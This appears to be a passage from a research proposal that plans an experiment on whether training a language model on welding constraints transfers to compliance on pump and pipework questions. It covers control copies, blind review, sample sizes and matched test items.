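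The experimenters should train all three copies on the same questions, with the same number of generated answers and training steps. They should also tune the learning rate separately for each copy, since Li and colleagues found that this setting alone could reverse the ranking of two methods. The copy trained on formatting rules shows whether practice at satisfying any checker has the same effect as practice with physical rules.

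All four copies would then answer questions about pumps and pipework. The checker for these answers should be written by people who did not work on the welding checker. Engineers who don't know which copy wrote which answer should review a sample of the passes and failures. The main result would be the share of first answers that are both complete and compliant.

Suppose the original complies fully on 60% of the pump questions, the quality-only copy on 63% and the constraints copy on 66%. A paper that compared only the original and the constraints copy would report a transfer of 6 points, but 3 of those points came from ordinary training on technical questions. Detecting the other 3 with 80% probability would take about 4,000 questions per copy, or fewer if the experimenters compare the copies question by question. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs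 of the same recipe can differ by a few points.

Only half of the pump questions should state the relevant rule. If the constraints copy improves only when the prompt states the rule, it has learned to follow stated limits, much as the models in the IFBench study did. If it also improves without the rule, it has become better at recalling and applying what it already knew. Rules found only in a particular piping code make a useful control, because training on welding can't have taught them, so any gain on those questions would need another explanation.

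Each question in a further set should include an impossible number, such as an output of 5,890 watts from the pump that draws 5,000, without asking the model to check anything. These questions would test whether the model has a general habit of checking. Each also needs a version with the same wording but a possible number, because otherwise a model could score well by objecting to everything.

The experimenters should test the welding questions too, since they can't learn much about transfer from a training run that doesn't improve compliance in its own field. Finally, they should repeat the experiment in reverse, training on pump rules and testing on welding questions. Transfer in only one direction might mean that one field's rules are easier, or that they include general laws that the other field needs.
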